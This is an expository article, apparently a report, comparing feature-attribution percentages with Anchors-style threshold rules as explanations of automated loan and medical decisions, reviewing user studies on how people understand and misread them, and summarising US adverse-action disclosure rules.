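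The word "because" may mislead non-experts further. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, point out that a causal explanation may cite causes that were necessary for the outcome or merely sufficient. But when people imagine how things could have turned out differently, they tend to undo causes that were necessary. An applicant who reads "refused because income is at most 30" and starts planning a second application is likely to assume, without noticing, that low income was necessary for the refusal.

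### A cliff that isn't there

A limit of 30 also wrongly suggests that something special happens at 30 in the loan model. The table shows that nothing does for an applicant with A's debt and years in the job. The last column is for a different lender, which uses the small decision tree described earlier and refuses only people who meet all three conditions.

| Income | Inside A's rule? | Loan formula | Decision tree |
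|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Yes | 44, refused | Refused |
| 30 | Yes | 46, refused | Refused |
| 31 | No | 48, refused | Approved |
| 36 | No | 58, refused | Approved |
| 37 | No | 60, approved | Approved |

With the formula, each extra thousand adds 2 points on either side of the limit. With the tree, there is a real jump at the limit, and the extra work would have got A the loan. Both lenders could send A the same rule, so A can't tell from the letter whether there is a jump at 30.

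The formula does produce one jump, from refusal to approval, when the score reaches 60. But the income at which this happens varies between applicants. It is 37 for A and 27 for someone with no debt and the same 2 years in the job.

A rule can also hide differences between people on the same side of a limit. Incomes of 15 and 30 both satisfy "at most 30", although they are 30 points apart in the score. The same problem arises in medical studies that divide patients into groups. *A comparison of methods to adjust for continuous covariates* gives the example of splitting patients at a body mass index of 25. An analysis with only these two groups estimates the same effect for 25 and 40, but puts 24.9 and 25 in different groups. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns that grouping discards information, and that the loss is greatest with two groups.

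Removing the numbers may help people understand an explanation, but it would make this problem worse by hiding how close someone was to the boundary. Warren and colleagues showed 127 people the predictions of a simulated app that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Participants understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more readily than explanations about quantities, such as body weight or units of alcohol. The researchers suggest that people may find it easier to follow advice to move a credit score "from bad to good" than advice to move it from 3.4 to 4.6.

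### Conditions that the rule leaves out

Applicant D has an income of 20, a debt of 30 and 1 year in the job. The shortest rule without exceptions for D contains only income and years in job, so D may conclude that the lender ignores debt.

D's debt takes 30 points off the score. The rule omits debt only because the lender would refuse D at any level of debt, given D's income and years in job.

That can change if D's income changes. With an income of 35 and the same debt of 30, D would score 43. Reducing the debt to 13 would then raise the score to 60, so debt, which the rule left out, would determine the result.

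If an Anchors rule leaves out a feature, that is even weaker evidence that the feature doesn't matter, because the rule can have exceptions. The rule "income at most 30 and debt at least 20" leaves out years in job, but the ten past applicants who met both conditions and still got the loan got it because they had been in their jobs a long time.

### Several conditions in a row

A's rule lists its three conditions in the same form, with no sign that one counts for more than another. Kliegr and colleagues expect readers to treat them as equally important, which they call unit bias. The conditions differ in at least two ways:

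| Feature | Effect on the score | Precision of the rule without this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 points per thousand | 88% |
| Debt | 1 point per thousand | 85% |
| Years in job | 3 points per year | 95% |

One more year in the job changes the score more than an extra thousand in income or debt. But removing the condition on years reduces the rule's precision the least, from 100% with all three conditions. Readers who look for a ranking in the rule may rely on the order of the conditions, since people tend to give more weight to what they read first. Reversing the order would not change the rule's meaning.

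Non-experts can misread even the word "and" in a threshold rule. It can mean that all the conditions must hold, but it can also combine groups, as in "he invited friends and colleagues". In an experiment that Kliegr and colleagues describe, participants shaded diagrams to show how they understood "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". About a quarter shaded everyone who belonged to either group.

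An applicant who reads A's rule in this way would expect the lender to refuse anyone who meets at least one condition. In the lender's records, 900 people do, and 399 of them got the loan. The rule covers only the 160 people who meet all three conditions. Adding a condition to a rule can only narrow the group it covers, but this reader would think it widens the group.

Misunderstanding "and" may be one reason why longer rules can seem more convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) found that people rated longer rules as more plausible on two of its datasets, one about mushrooms and one about quality. A repeat of the test with people who had correctly answered questions about "and" showed that misunderstanding the word could not fully explain the preference for longer mushroom rules. Kliegr and colleagues suggest that people may also like extra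 information in general, even when it is irrelevant. A lender that adds unnecessary conditions to look thorough could therefore make its explanation more persuasive without making it more informative.

### A model's cut-off taken for a medical limit

A cut-off in a model's rule looks like the official limits people are used to, such as a speed limit or the blood glucose level at which doctors diagnose diabetes, but it has a different origin.

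Suppose a model predicts a high risk of diabetes for a patient, and the explanation is "glucose at least 130 and age at least 45" (the numbers are invented). A patient with a reading of 132 might take the rule for a diagnosis, and one with 128 might take it as a sign of good health, but both would be wrong to do so. The rule describes when the model predicts a high risk, and the limit of 130 applies only together with the age condition. Medical authorities set diagnostic limits for use across many patients, and those limits don't change when a hospital retrains its model.

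One model can also produce several cut-offs for the same measurement. *RuleMatrix* (2018), a tool for displaying rules, used 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, to describe a neural network trained on a diabetes dataset. In a list like this, two rules can use different glucose cut-offs because their other conditions differ, and neither cut-off has to match the one a doctor would use.

Medical statisticians have argued for decades about cut-offs that researchers find by searching their data. In *Categorising continuous variables*, a letter to a cancer journal, Altman (1991) objected to a method that chose cut-offs this way and called its dependence on the data a serious problem. He considered it reasonable to fix the scheme in advance, for instance by making three groups of equal size. Similarly, the REMARK guidance says that splitting at the median does not introduce bias, but it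 warns against trying many cut-offs and keeping the one with the smallest p-value (the result least likely to arise by chance if the measurement had no effect). *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* adds that results can vary with the cut-off chosen.

Many rule-learning methods place a cut-off wherever it best separates the outcomes in the data, much like the search Altman criticized. The equal-sized bins that Anchors can use are closer to Altman's recommendation, since the software sets their edges without using the outcomes. But, like the lender's bins, they depend on who is in the records, so a cut-off would move if the hospital started treating sicker people.

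Doctors may be as likely as patients to confuse the two kinds of limit. *Categorisation of continuous exposure variables revisited*, a response to a large study of blood glucose in pregnancy, notes that grouping data reflects clinical practice, where decisions usually fall into categories. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs a cut-off, and a model's rule appears to supply one.

### Narrow rules and high percentages

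Jin and colleagues found that some people without technical knowledge mistook rules for instructions that humans had given the AI. An applicant who makes this mistake would think A's rule was a policy written by someone at the lender. The explanation software actually derived the rule from the formula to account for A's result, and the rule covers only 16% of past applicants.

The mistake can make the lender seem unfair. Applicant C, who narrowly missed the cut-off, could receive a rule with an income limit of 33. If A and C compared letters, they might suspect the lender of holding them to different standards, even though it used the same formula for both.

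A precision figure brings its own problems. Anchors might give A the shorter rule, "income at most 30 and debt at least 20", with a precision of 95%. Another applicant who meets both conditions might take this as a certain refusal, or as a personal 95% chance of one. The records support neither reading:

| Past applicants who meet the shorter rule | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| At most 6 years in the job | 160 | 160 (100%) |
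| More than 6 years in the job | 40 | 30 (75%) |
| Total | 200 | 190 (95%) |

The 95% figure is an average over two groups with different prospects. Someone who knows their own years in the job can make a more accurate estimate, but the rule doesn't show that years in the job matter.

A rule's high precision can also rest on very few cases. Suppose a rule covered just five past applicants, all of them refused. Its precision in the records would be 100%, but even if the lender normally refused only 80% of such people, five refusals in a row would occur about a third of the time. People are poor at allowing for small samples. Kliegr and colleagues cite a classic problem in which participants had to say whether a large or a small hospital more often has days when over 60% of newborns are boys. Only 22% correctly chose the small one. Kliegr and colleagues predict that analysts will substantially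 overrate rules with high precision and few supporting cases.

Finally, a rule's precision measures how often the model makes the same prediction for the people the rule covers, not how often that prediction is correct. If a rule explains the prediction "will not repay" with a precision of 95%, the model makes that prediction for 95% of the people the rule covers. The proportion who would fail to repay could be much lower. A reader who misses this may trust a wrong prediction because it comes with a high-precision rule.

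### Following wrong advice

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations make people follow a system's advice, even when it is wrong. Participants without diabetes imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictional system advised a higher or lower dose than usual. One group also saw a rule, another saw two similar past situations, and a third saw no explanation. The researchers wrote the rules themselves. Each rule gave the condition behind the advice and a condition that would have changed it, which is more than A's rule provides.

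Two experiments each had 45 participants. The first tested understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it.

The second experiment used a system that was right only two-thirds of the time, partly because some of its cut-offs were wrong. For example, under the correct rules the dose was higher when the temperature was above 26 °C, but the system's cut-off was 31 °C. Participants again had 18 practice situations, this time with feedback that let them discover the errors. They then made 30 decisions with the system's advice.

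| What the researchers measured | Rules compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Naming the deciding factor | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Predicting advice in new situations | No significant difference |
| Rating of own understanding | Higher (p = 0.001) |
| Following the advice, right or wrong | More often (p = 0.049) |
| Making the correct decision | No significant difference |

The first experiment is consistent with the misreadings above. Participants who saw rules felt they understood the system better and could pick out the factor that mattered, but they were not significantly better at predicting what it would do next. Their ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their results. Many participants who saw explanations said they had trouble applying them to new situations.

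The second result is the most relevant to wrong advice, but it is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation seem to persuade people to follow advice "even when incorrect", but they counted right and wrong advice together. Suppose a participant followed three more pieces of advice than before, regardless of whether they were right. On average, two would be right and one wrong, for a net gain of one correct decision in 30. Groups of about 15 people are too small to detect such a gain reliably. The results are therefore consistent with people following good and bad advice alike, but they do not prove it.

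The effect of rules also depended on one participant in the rules group, who followed only a third of the advice. The researchers found that excluding this person changed the outcome, then reported the results with that exclusion. The effect of the past situations was much clearer (p < 0.001).

No direct replication appears to exist, but a larger study has since tested rules from a real method. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests. One of the six groups saw Anchors rules with their precision and coverage. The rules had a precision target of 95%, but the AI's predictions were wrong for three of the eight requests.

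Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the rules did not clearly help or harm people's decisions. Overall, participants agreed with the three wrong predictions between 72% and 85% of the time. Only one group saw rules, so rules can't account for most of this agreement. Twelve participants found the rules useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that they were hard to understand or lacked reasoning.

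A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), measured responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, but used explanations in ordinary language instead of rules. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, this is not evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

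Explanations can reduce blind trust if they make a mistake obvious. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) used a maze task in which some explanations highlighted the point where the AI's route crossed a wall. The easier the mistake was to see, the less often people followed the wrong answer, although only 15 people saw the highlighted version. Anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong, but a rule with a cut-off of 31 °C looks as reasonable as one with 26 °C unless the reader knows the correct value or has seen the system fail.

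## Which kind do people understand better in experiments?

Readers did better with attributions in some experiments and with rules in others. Much of this disagreement comes from the different tasks researchers gave them. For example, someone can read every bar on a feature-importance chart correctly and still be unable to predict the model's next decision.

### Tasks that test understanding

Researchers use several kinds of task, and the loan model can illustrate each of them:

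| Task | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Reading | Which feature has the largest share in A's explanation? |
| Forward prediction | An applicant has an income of 25, a debt of 30 and 4 years in the job. What will the lender decide? |
| Counterfactual prediction | Change one of A's values so that the lender approves the loan. |
| Decision | Will this applicant repay the loan? |

Forward and counterfactual prediction both test whether a reader can work out what the model would do. The decision task also depends on the facts of the case, since a person could know the lender's formula and still not know who will repay.

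A's two explanations help readers with different tasks. The percentages "Income 42%, debt 33%, years in job 25%" answer the reading question directly but don't help a reader predict the decision for the new applicant. A's rule (income at most 30, debt at least 20, years in job at most 6) covers that applicant, so a reader can correctly predict a refusal, but it doesn't give each feature's share for comparison. As shown earlier, neither explanation answers the counterfactual question.

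### Conflicting early results

Psychologists compared the two styles of reasoning long before explainable AI existed. According to a review by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, research on human judgement found that adding up cues, even with equal weights, worked well compared with informal rules. Other work found that short, explicit rules could rival a statistical formula when time or information was limited.

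Studies of machine-learning explanations are divided in much the same way. According to the review, Anchors rules led to more precise and less effortful forward predictions in some tasks. But Hase and Bansal (2020) found that LIME's weights helped people predict a model's output more than rules did, and that neither had a clear advantage in counterfactual prediction. Slack and colleagues (2019) found decision trees easier to interpret than logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features. Arora and colleagues (2022) found some benefit from a linear model's weights when people edited a text to change a prediction.

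These studies used different data, displays and tasks, so their results are hard to compare with one another.

### Weights and rules on wine and mushrooms

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim held more of these conditions constant. They trained one neural network to sort wines by quality and another to sort mushrooms by edibility, using six features for each. Participants saw the outcomes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they could not rely on what they already knew about poisonous mushrooms.

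One group saw weights, another saw rules as a decision tree, and a hybrid group sometimes saw weights and sometimes rules. In total, 340 people completed more than 27,000 trials. Each person predicted the network's output for 40 cases, with feedback after each one, and then tried to change its output in another 40. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to rely on memory in the rest.

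These weights were the factors in a formula, which are different from contribution shares, as explained in the first section. Anyone who knows the loan model's factors and cut-off can work out the result for every applicant, which is impossible with shares of 42%, 33% and 25%. Good results for weights are therefore not evidence that people understand percentages.

The paper reports only differences with p-values below 0.005. Three comparisons between weights and rules met that standard:

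| Task | Data | Correct with weights | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction, explanation hidden | Wine | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Forward prediction, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Counterfactual prediction | Wine | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Guessing would give 50% in forward prediction, and even the best group was well short of perfect. With the explanation visible, the rules group scored 74.8% on wine, which was not significantly different from the weights group's score. The groups also did not differ significantly in counterfactual prediction on mushrooms.

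The shape of the data may explain why weights did better on wine and rules on mushrooms. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe the effects of the wine features as more nearly linear, whereas the mushroom data had more relationships that a sum of weights represents poorly. In the loan example, the lender's formula is a set of weights, and a small tree can only approximate it. But if a lender instead refused people only when they met all three conditions of A's rule, a small tree would describe its decisions exactly and no set of weights would. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may have made it easier to use.

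Complexity made no significant difference. Some participants had a two-level tree or three non-zero weights, and others had a three-level tree or six non-zero weights. These explanations are all small, so the result may not extend to a ten-level tree.

The comparison also leaves out many of the people most likely to struggle, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check on the displays before the experiment.

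### Remembering weights and rules

Hiding the explanation hurt the rules group much more than the weights group. Without the tree, the rules group's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. The weights group's accuracy did not change significantly in either case.

Interviews held before the main experiment suggest a reason. The researchers asked 24 students to think aloud as they used the explanations. Some multiplied each value by its weight and estimated the total. Others ignored the exact weights and remembered only which features counted for or against an outcome, then judged from the bars whether each value was high or low.

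For the loan model, this shortcut would mean remembering that income and years in job help an applicant, while debt hurts. It gives the right answer in clear cases but is unreliable when an applicant's score is close to 60.

A tree is harder to reconstruct from memory because a reader has to recall which feature comes first, its cut-off, and which test follows each answer. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct cut-off was 0.72. A mistake near the top can send the reader down the wrong branch, whereas a slightly wrong weight may still leave the total on the correct side of the cut-off.

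This difference matters more for a doctor or loan officer who sees many explanations and gradually forms an idea of how the model works than for someone reading a single letter.

Participants in the hybrid group did no better with an explanation visible than without one, and the paper reports no significant advantage for them over either of the other groups. In each trial with an explanation, they saw either the weights or the tree, chosen at random, so the experiment did not test showing both at once.

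To study how people chose between the formats, the researchers fitted a computer simulation of human reasoning to the participants' answers. The simulated hybrid readers mostly followed the tree, even for wine, where judging the features by their rough weights was slightly more accurate. Following the tree was about two seconds faster. If real readers also give up some accuracy for speed, they may prefer a rule because it is quick to use, not because they understand it better.

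### Why changing a result was harder

In the forward task, readers use the given feature values to work out a result. In the counterfactual task, they have to choose which feature to change, in which direction and by how much. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people were less accurate on the counterfactual task. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because guessing gives 50% accuracy in the forward task but has no fixed success rate in the counterfactual task. Participants also always did the counterfactual task second and received no feedback on it.

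Some people avoided the reasoning and repeated a change from an earlier trial, such as raising the alcohol content, whether or not it suited the new case. According to the simulation, people in the rules group did this in about 43% of counterfactual trials, and it was the least successful strategy.

The rules also had a disadvantage largely unrelated to how well people understood them. Both the tree and the weights were simplified approximations of the network. The researchers had selected cases in which the explanation and the network agreed 90% of the time, but that agreement did not extend to the altered cases. They counted an answer as correct only if it changed the network's prediction, so someone could follow the tree perfectly and still fail.

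The small decision tree from earlier sections would mislead a reader about the loan formula in the same way. If A's income rises to 31, the tree predicts approval, but the formula still leads to a refusal.

The simulation of the wine task had a similar result. Simulated readers who moved a value across a threshold in the tree changed the tree's prediction 61% of the time but the network's only 33% of the time. Those who calculated the required change from the weights changed the linear model's prediction 57% of the time and the network's 47% of the time. The two methods would have scored about the same if the researchers had judged answers against the explanation instead of the network.

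The real participants followed a similar pattern. Their instructions were to make a change that was just large enough, and people with rules made more cautious changes, probably because they remembered exact thresholds. People who remembered only rough weights were more likely to overshoot, which helped when the explanation put the boundary in the wrong place. The gap between 43.6% and 26.8% therefore partly reflects how well each explanation imitated the network.

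### Six displays of the same loan decisions

A different test produced a much larger gap in favour of attributions. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of displaying the decisions of a model that approved or refused loans. Its studies had 818 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning. One study compared six displays with 438 of the participants, about 73 per display.

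Every participant saw the same seven scenarios, including one that compared a man and a woman with otherwise identical values. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. After each scenario, participants answered three comprehension questions:

- Will this model approve the loan for this person?
- What feature has the most predictive power for this decision?
- Which features are pushing the model towards "yes" or "no"?

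| Display | Main content | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Signed weight for each feature | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall chart | Signed contributions, stacked from a baseline | 39.7 |
| SHAP force chart | The same contributions in a single bar | 38.7 |
| ELI5 | Table of signed contributions | 36.3 |
| Ceteris paribus profiles | Curves that show the output as one feature changes | 23.9 |
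| Anchors | Rule with its precision, plus example cases | 23.0 |

The scores count correct answers over all the scenarios. Attributions scored much higher than rules, but an attribution chart directly shows the answers to two of the three questions. The reader can answer the second question by finding the longest bar and the third by looking at the colours or signs. An Anchors rule does not rank its conditions, and it omits features that pushed against the prediction.

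These two questions also supplied about four-fifths of LIME's 41.2 points. Of those points, 27.8 came from the question about direction, which could have several correct features for each applicant, and 5.7 came from the question about the most important feature.

To make the displays comparable, the researchers standardized the order of importance, using the ranking from SHAP, an attribution method, as the default. People who saw only a rule therefore had to match a ranking that their display did not contain. In the loan example, applicant D's shortest rule leaves out debt, although SHAP gives debt twice the contribution of years in job, so a reader could not get that ranking from the rule.

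Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that comprehension questions always depend to some extent on what a display's designers meant to convey, and that the curves were not designed to show importance. Questions about what would happen if someone worked five more hours a week would have favoured the curves, because a reader could look up the answer on them.

One of their follow-up experiments supports this interpretation. Two groups saw the same curves for the same model, but one group could also move the mouse over them to see the model's output and the size and direction of each feature's effect. That group no longer had to infer the answers to the three comprehension questions, and it scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher.

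The result still supports stating directly which feature contributed most when readers need to know it. But the experiment does not establish that people find value ranges harder to understand than contributions.

### Understanding and trust

The loan model in this study approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also asked participants whether the model seemed discriminatory and how much they trusted it.

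People who scored higher on the study's measure of understanding trusted the model slightly less (a correlation of −0.28). This correlation almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for how biased people thought the model was. This suggests that the clearer displays reduced trust by revealing a real problem.

Participants perceived the least bias with the curves (a score of 10.5) and with Anchors (11.9). Scores for the attribution displays ranged from 12.6 to 15.0. An attribution chart lists sex with its contribution whenever sex moved the prediction, whereas a rule can leave it out if the other conditions are enough. A reader checking whether a model uses a particular feature may therefore learn more from attributions.

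This measure also has a weakness, since some participants called even a fairer version of the model discriminatory for including sex and age among its inputs. A display that names those features more prominently may increase suspicion whether or not the model is discriminatory.

### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

Unlike these tests, the one in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) rewarded people for recognizing that an explanation could not answer a question. Xuan later led the *Explanation Navigator* experiment on SHAP charts, which used a similar "cannot tell" answer.

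The earlier study had 200 participants in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had negligible or no knowledge of machine learning. They judged explanations of a model that predicted whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Half saw explanations of a decision tree and half saw explanations of a logistic regression model. Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and patient:

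- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall, without a direction.
- **Decision surface:** a chart of the model's prediction for every combination of two features, with the patient's other values fixed.
- **Counterfactual explanation:** a sentence that gave a small change in two features that would alter the result.
- **Model architecture:** the complete tree, or the regression formula with a table of its weights.

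For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false. The other statement sounded relevant, but the explanation did not contain the answer, so "cannot infer" was correct. For example, the feature-importance chart could not show whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk.

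| Explanation | Correct about what it states | Correct about what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | About 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients in the paper. Random choice among three answers would have been right 33% of the time, so most of these results are worse than guessing. People tended to believe that the explanation justified a conclusion that it did not, rather than just being unsure of its limits.

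People often assumed that the two features in a decision surface or counterfactual mattered most. But the researchers had picked the decision surface's features at random from those the model used, and the counterfactual gave a change that would alter the prediction without ranking the features. People also inferred from the importance chart whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

People who misread the importance chart or the model architecture were significantly more confident than those who saw its limits. The difference was not significant for decision surfaces and counterfactuals. But for all four types, when the explanation did contain the answer, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong.

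Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to over-interpret. Participants were worst at recognizing the limits of the two explanation types they read most accurately. But four types are too few to establish that clarity causes over-interpretation. Participants may also have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer", which was correct for 4 of the 8 questions but was chosen fewer than 2 times on average.

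The study did not include a threshold rule. The nearest equivalent is the decision surface, which also shows the values for which a prediction holds. For A, with years in job fixed at 2, such a chart would show a refusal wherever 2 × income − debt is below 54. A reader could see at once that an income of 38 would be enough with A's debt of 20. But the reader might conclude that years in job hardly matter, since the chart doesn't show them.

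The 85% for decision surfaces and 68% for feature importance do not establish that people understand absolute explanations better, because each type of explanation was tested with its own statements, and different statements could have produced a different order. The researchers tried to make the statements equally difficult, but the one about the decision surface required people to find a point on a chart, while the one about model architecture required them to trace a tree or work through a formula.

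### Do readers make better decisions?

A bank or hospital may care more about whether staff make good decisions with a model than whether they can describe it. The loan experiment by Cau and Spano, described in the previous section, tested how good people's decisions were. One group saw Anchors rules, and three others saw SHAP contributions, similar past cases or counterfactual cases. A fifth group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, and a sixth had no AI.

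The researchers expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but its result did not meet their threshold for significance (p = 0.035; they required p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came a little closer but also missed it (p = 0.015), and rules showed no such tendency. The paper's summary nevertheless says that counterfactuals improved accuracy. That claim relies on a later exploratory analysis, so it still needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

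Participants rated the counterfactual cases as significantly harder to understand than the SHAP chart, even though the counterfactuals had the more promising accuracy result.

The study also measured need for cognition, or how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Among people who saw explanations, the high and low groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task. If a rule or chart only helped readers willing to study it, the high group should have benefited more. Both groups ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions and the explanation second.

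The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than the type of explanation. The odds that a participant agreed with the AI were about 3.4 times as high when its stated confidence was high as when it was low.

These results don't measure how well people understood the AI. It was right about five of the eight requests, so someone who understood it perfectly and copied every prediction would have scored 62.5%. Participants made the correct decision about 52% of the time on average. To do better than the AI, they would have had to recognize its mistakes, and an accurate explanation of a wrong prediction doesn't necessarily show that the prediction is wrong.

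The comparison of eight Shapley versions by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also did not include rules, so it cannot show whether rules would have done better. Participants decided whether a case was risky, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong and the explanation as clear or confusing. The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

Developers often choose between explanation methods using automatic measures. One such measure is whether the scores concentrate on a few features, which developers assume makes an explanation easier to use. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that these measures poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt, so a lender could not use them in place of a test with real readers.

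### How the questions decide the winner

Suppose a researcher gives A's percentages to one group and A's rule to another, then asks both groups the same six questions. This table shows what a perfect reader could answer from each explanation alone:

| Question | From the percentages | From the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature accounts for most of the gap between A and the average applicant? | Income | Cannot tell |
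| Did debt contribute more to that gap than years in job? | Yes | Cannot tell |
| Would the lender still refuse A after four more years in the job? | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Would it refuse someone with an income of 25, a debt of 30 and 4 years in the job? | Cannot tell | Yes |
| Would it approve A with an income of 37? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Does income matter most for every applicant? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

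People shown the percentages would score higher on a test made up of the first two questions, while people shown the rule would score higher on the next two. A researcher using either test could honestly report a difference in "comprehension", but would mainly have measured whether the explanation contained the answers.

The comparison of six displays by Kaufman and colleagues is close to the first of these tests. The insulin experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, described in the previous section, shows what happens when the task changes but the explanation stays the same. Rules helped people name the deciding factor but did not significantly help them predict the system's advice, so reporting only one of these results would have given a different impression of the rules.

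Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people did better with weights on one dataset and with rules on the other, even though weights and trees can both answer a forward-prediction question. The choice of question therefore doesn't fully explain the results. Unfair questions don't explain the difference in how well people remembered the two formats either.

Allowing "cannot tell" as an answer makes the comparison fairer, because a reader can get all six questions right with either explanation. But this tests whether people recognize an explanation's limits, not whether the explanation is useful. Even a blank letter would allow a perfect score, since "cannot tell" would always be correct. A researcher therefore has to report separately how many questions an explanation can answer and how well people recognize that it cannot answer the rest.

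No study described here compared bare percentages with a threshold rule for the same refusal. The relative explanations in these studies were the multipliers in a formula, signed contributions for one case, or importance scores for a whole model. Each either gives information that "income 42%, debt 33%, years in job 25%" lacks or measures something different. A lender choosing between A's two letters would have to run its own test, with questions based on what applicants need to do. For applicants who plan to reapply, the test would include the fifth question in the table, which they can't answer from either letter.

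## Which of the two do laws on automated decisions ask for?

The law may set a minimum for what a lender tells a refused applicant, so the lender is not entirely free to choose between A's two letters. The main US rule requires a short list of reasons, and the main EU rule requires an understandable account of how the decision was made. Neither requires contribution percentages or a threshold rule, although US lenders may choose their reasons using the same kind of comparison that produces the percentages.

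### The reasons a US lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a federal law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains its detailed requirements. A lender must give refused applicants its reasons or tell them they have a right to ask for them. *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a website for bankers, quotes the central provision, which requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. It is not enough to say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so the lender can't just write that A scored 46 and needed 60.

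The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues the regulation, also publishes an official commentary on it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, but listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

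Apart from the standard legal wording, A's notice could therefore be as short as this:

> We have refused your application for credit. The principal reasons were your income, your debt and your length of employment.

This contains less information than either of A's explanations. It has no percentages, so A can't tell which factor counted most. It has no values or cut-offs, so A can't tell how far the refusal extends or what would have led to approval. It also leaves out whether each factor was too high or too low. A will probably guess that the income was too low and the debt too high, but guessing is harder with "age of automobile", another of the commentary's examples. The lender must disclose such a factor even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

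A could also receive two lists. If the lender used a credit score based on a credit report, another federal law requires the lender to disclose that score and usually up to four key factors behind it. Those factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, and the commentary states that they do not replace the lender's own reasons.

### How the lender picks its reasons

A real scoring system may have dozens of factors, so the lender needs a way to select the principal ones. The CFPB accepts two methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The difference is whose average the lender uses:

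- applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval
- all applicants

Comparing A with all applicants means choosing the average applicant as the baseline. In the loan model, A receives 60 points for income, −20 for debt and 6 for years in job, while the average applicant receives 70, −12 and 12. A falls short by 10, 8 and 6 points, which convert to "income 42%, debt 33%, years in job 25%". For a linear model, this comparison is the same calculation as SHAP with the same baseline, without the final step of turning points into percentages.

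The other method can produce a different notice. If the applicants who narrowly passed had the same average values as the just-approved applicant in the earlier two-baseline comparison, A's largest shortfall would be in debt, followed by income, and years in job would no longer be listed. The commentary allows either notice and does not require the lender to tell A which comparison it used. It also allows any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method.

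The official methods avoid one problem with contribution shares because they count only shortfalls. Applicant F's above-average income raised the score, so income would have a contribution share of 26% but would not be listed among the reasons for refusal.

A threshold rule could fall short of the US requirements. Applicant D's shortest rule leaves out debt, yet compared with the group that narrowly passed, D lost 22 points for debt, as many as for income. The commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason, so a lender that sent D only the rule would probably break this requirement.

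Rules have a clearer place when a single fact, such as a declaration of bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal. The lender must then disclose that specific factor, regardless of how the applicant compares with others. But if the lender automatically refused everyone with less than a year in their job, it could apparently still give "length of employment" as the reason without stating the one-year limit.

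Both official methods assume that each factor has its own points, which isn't true of a model where the effect of income depends on debt. The lender could use SHAP to divide the score, but the commentary doesn't cover how to treat absent features.

### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

In May 2022, the CFPB announced that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022), a position it set out in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). A later circular (CFPB, 2023) addressed lenders that use AI and choose reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms, even when none of those reasons is accurate or specific.

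Neither circular is current guidance any more. The agency's own list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, shows that it withdrew both on May 12, 2025.

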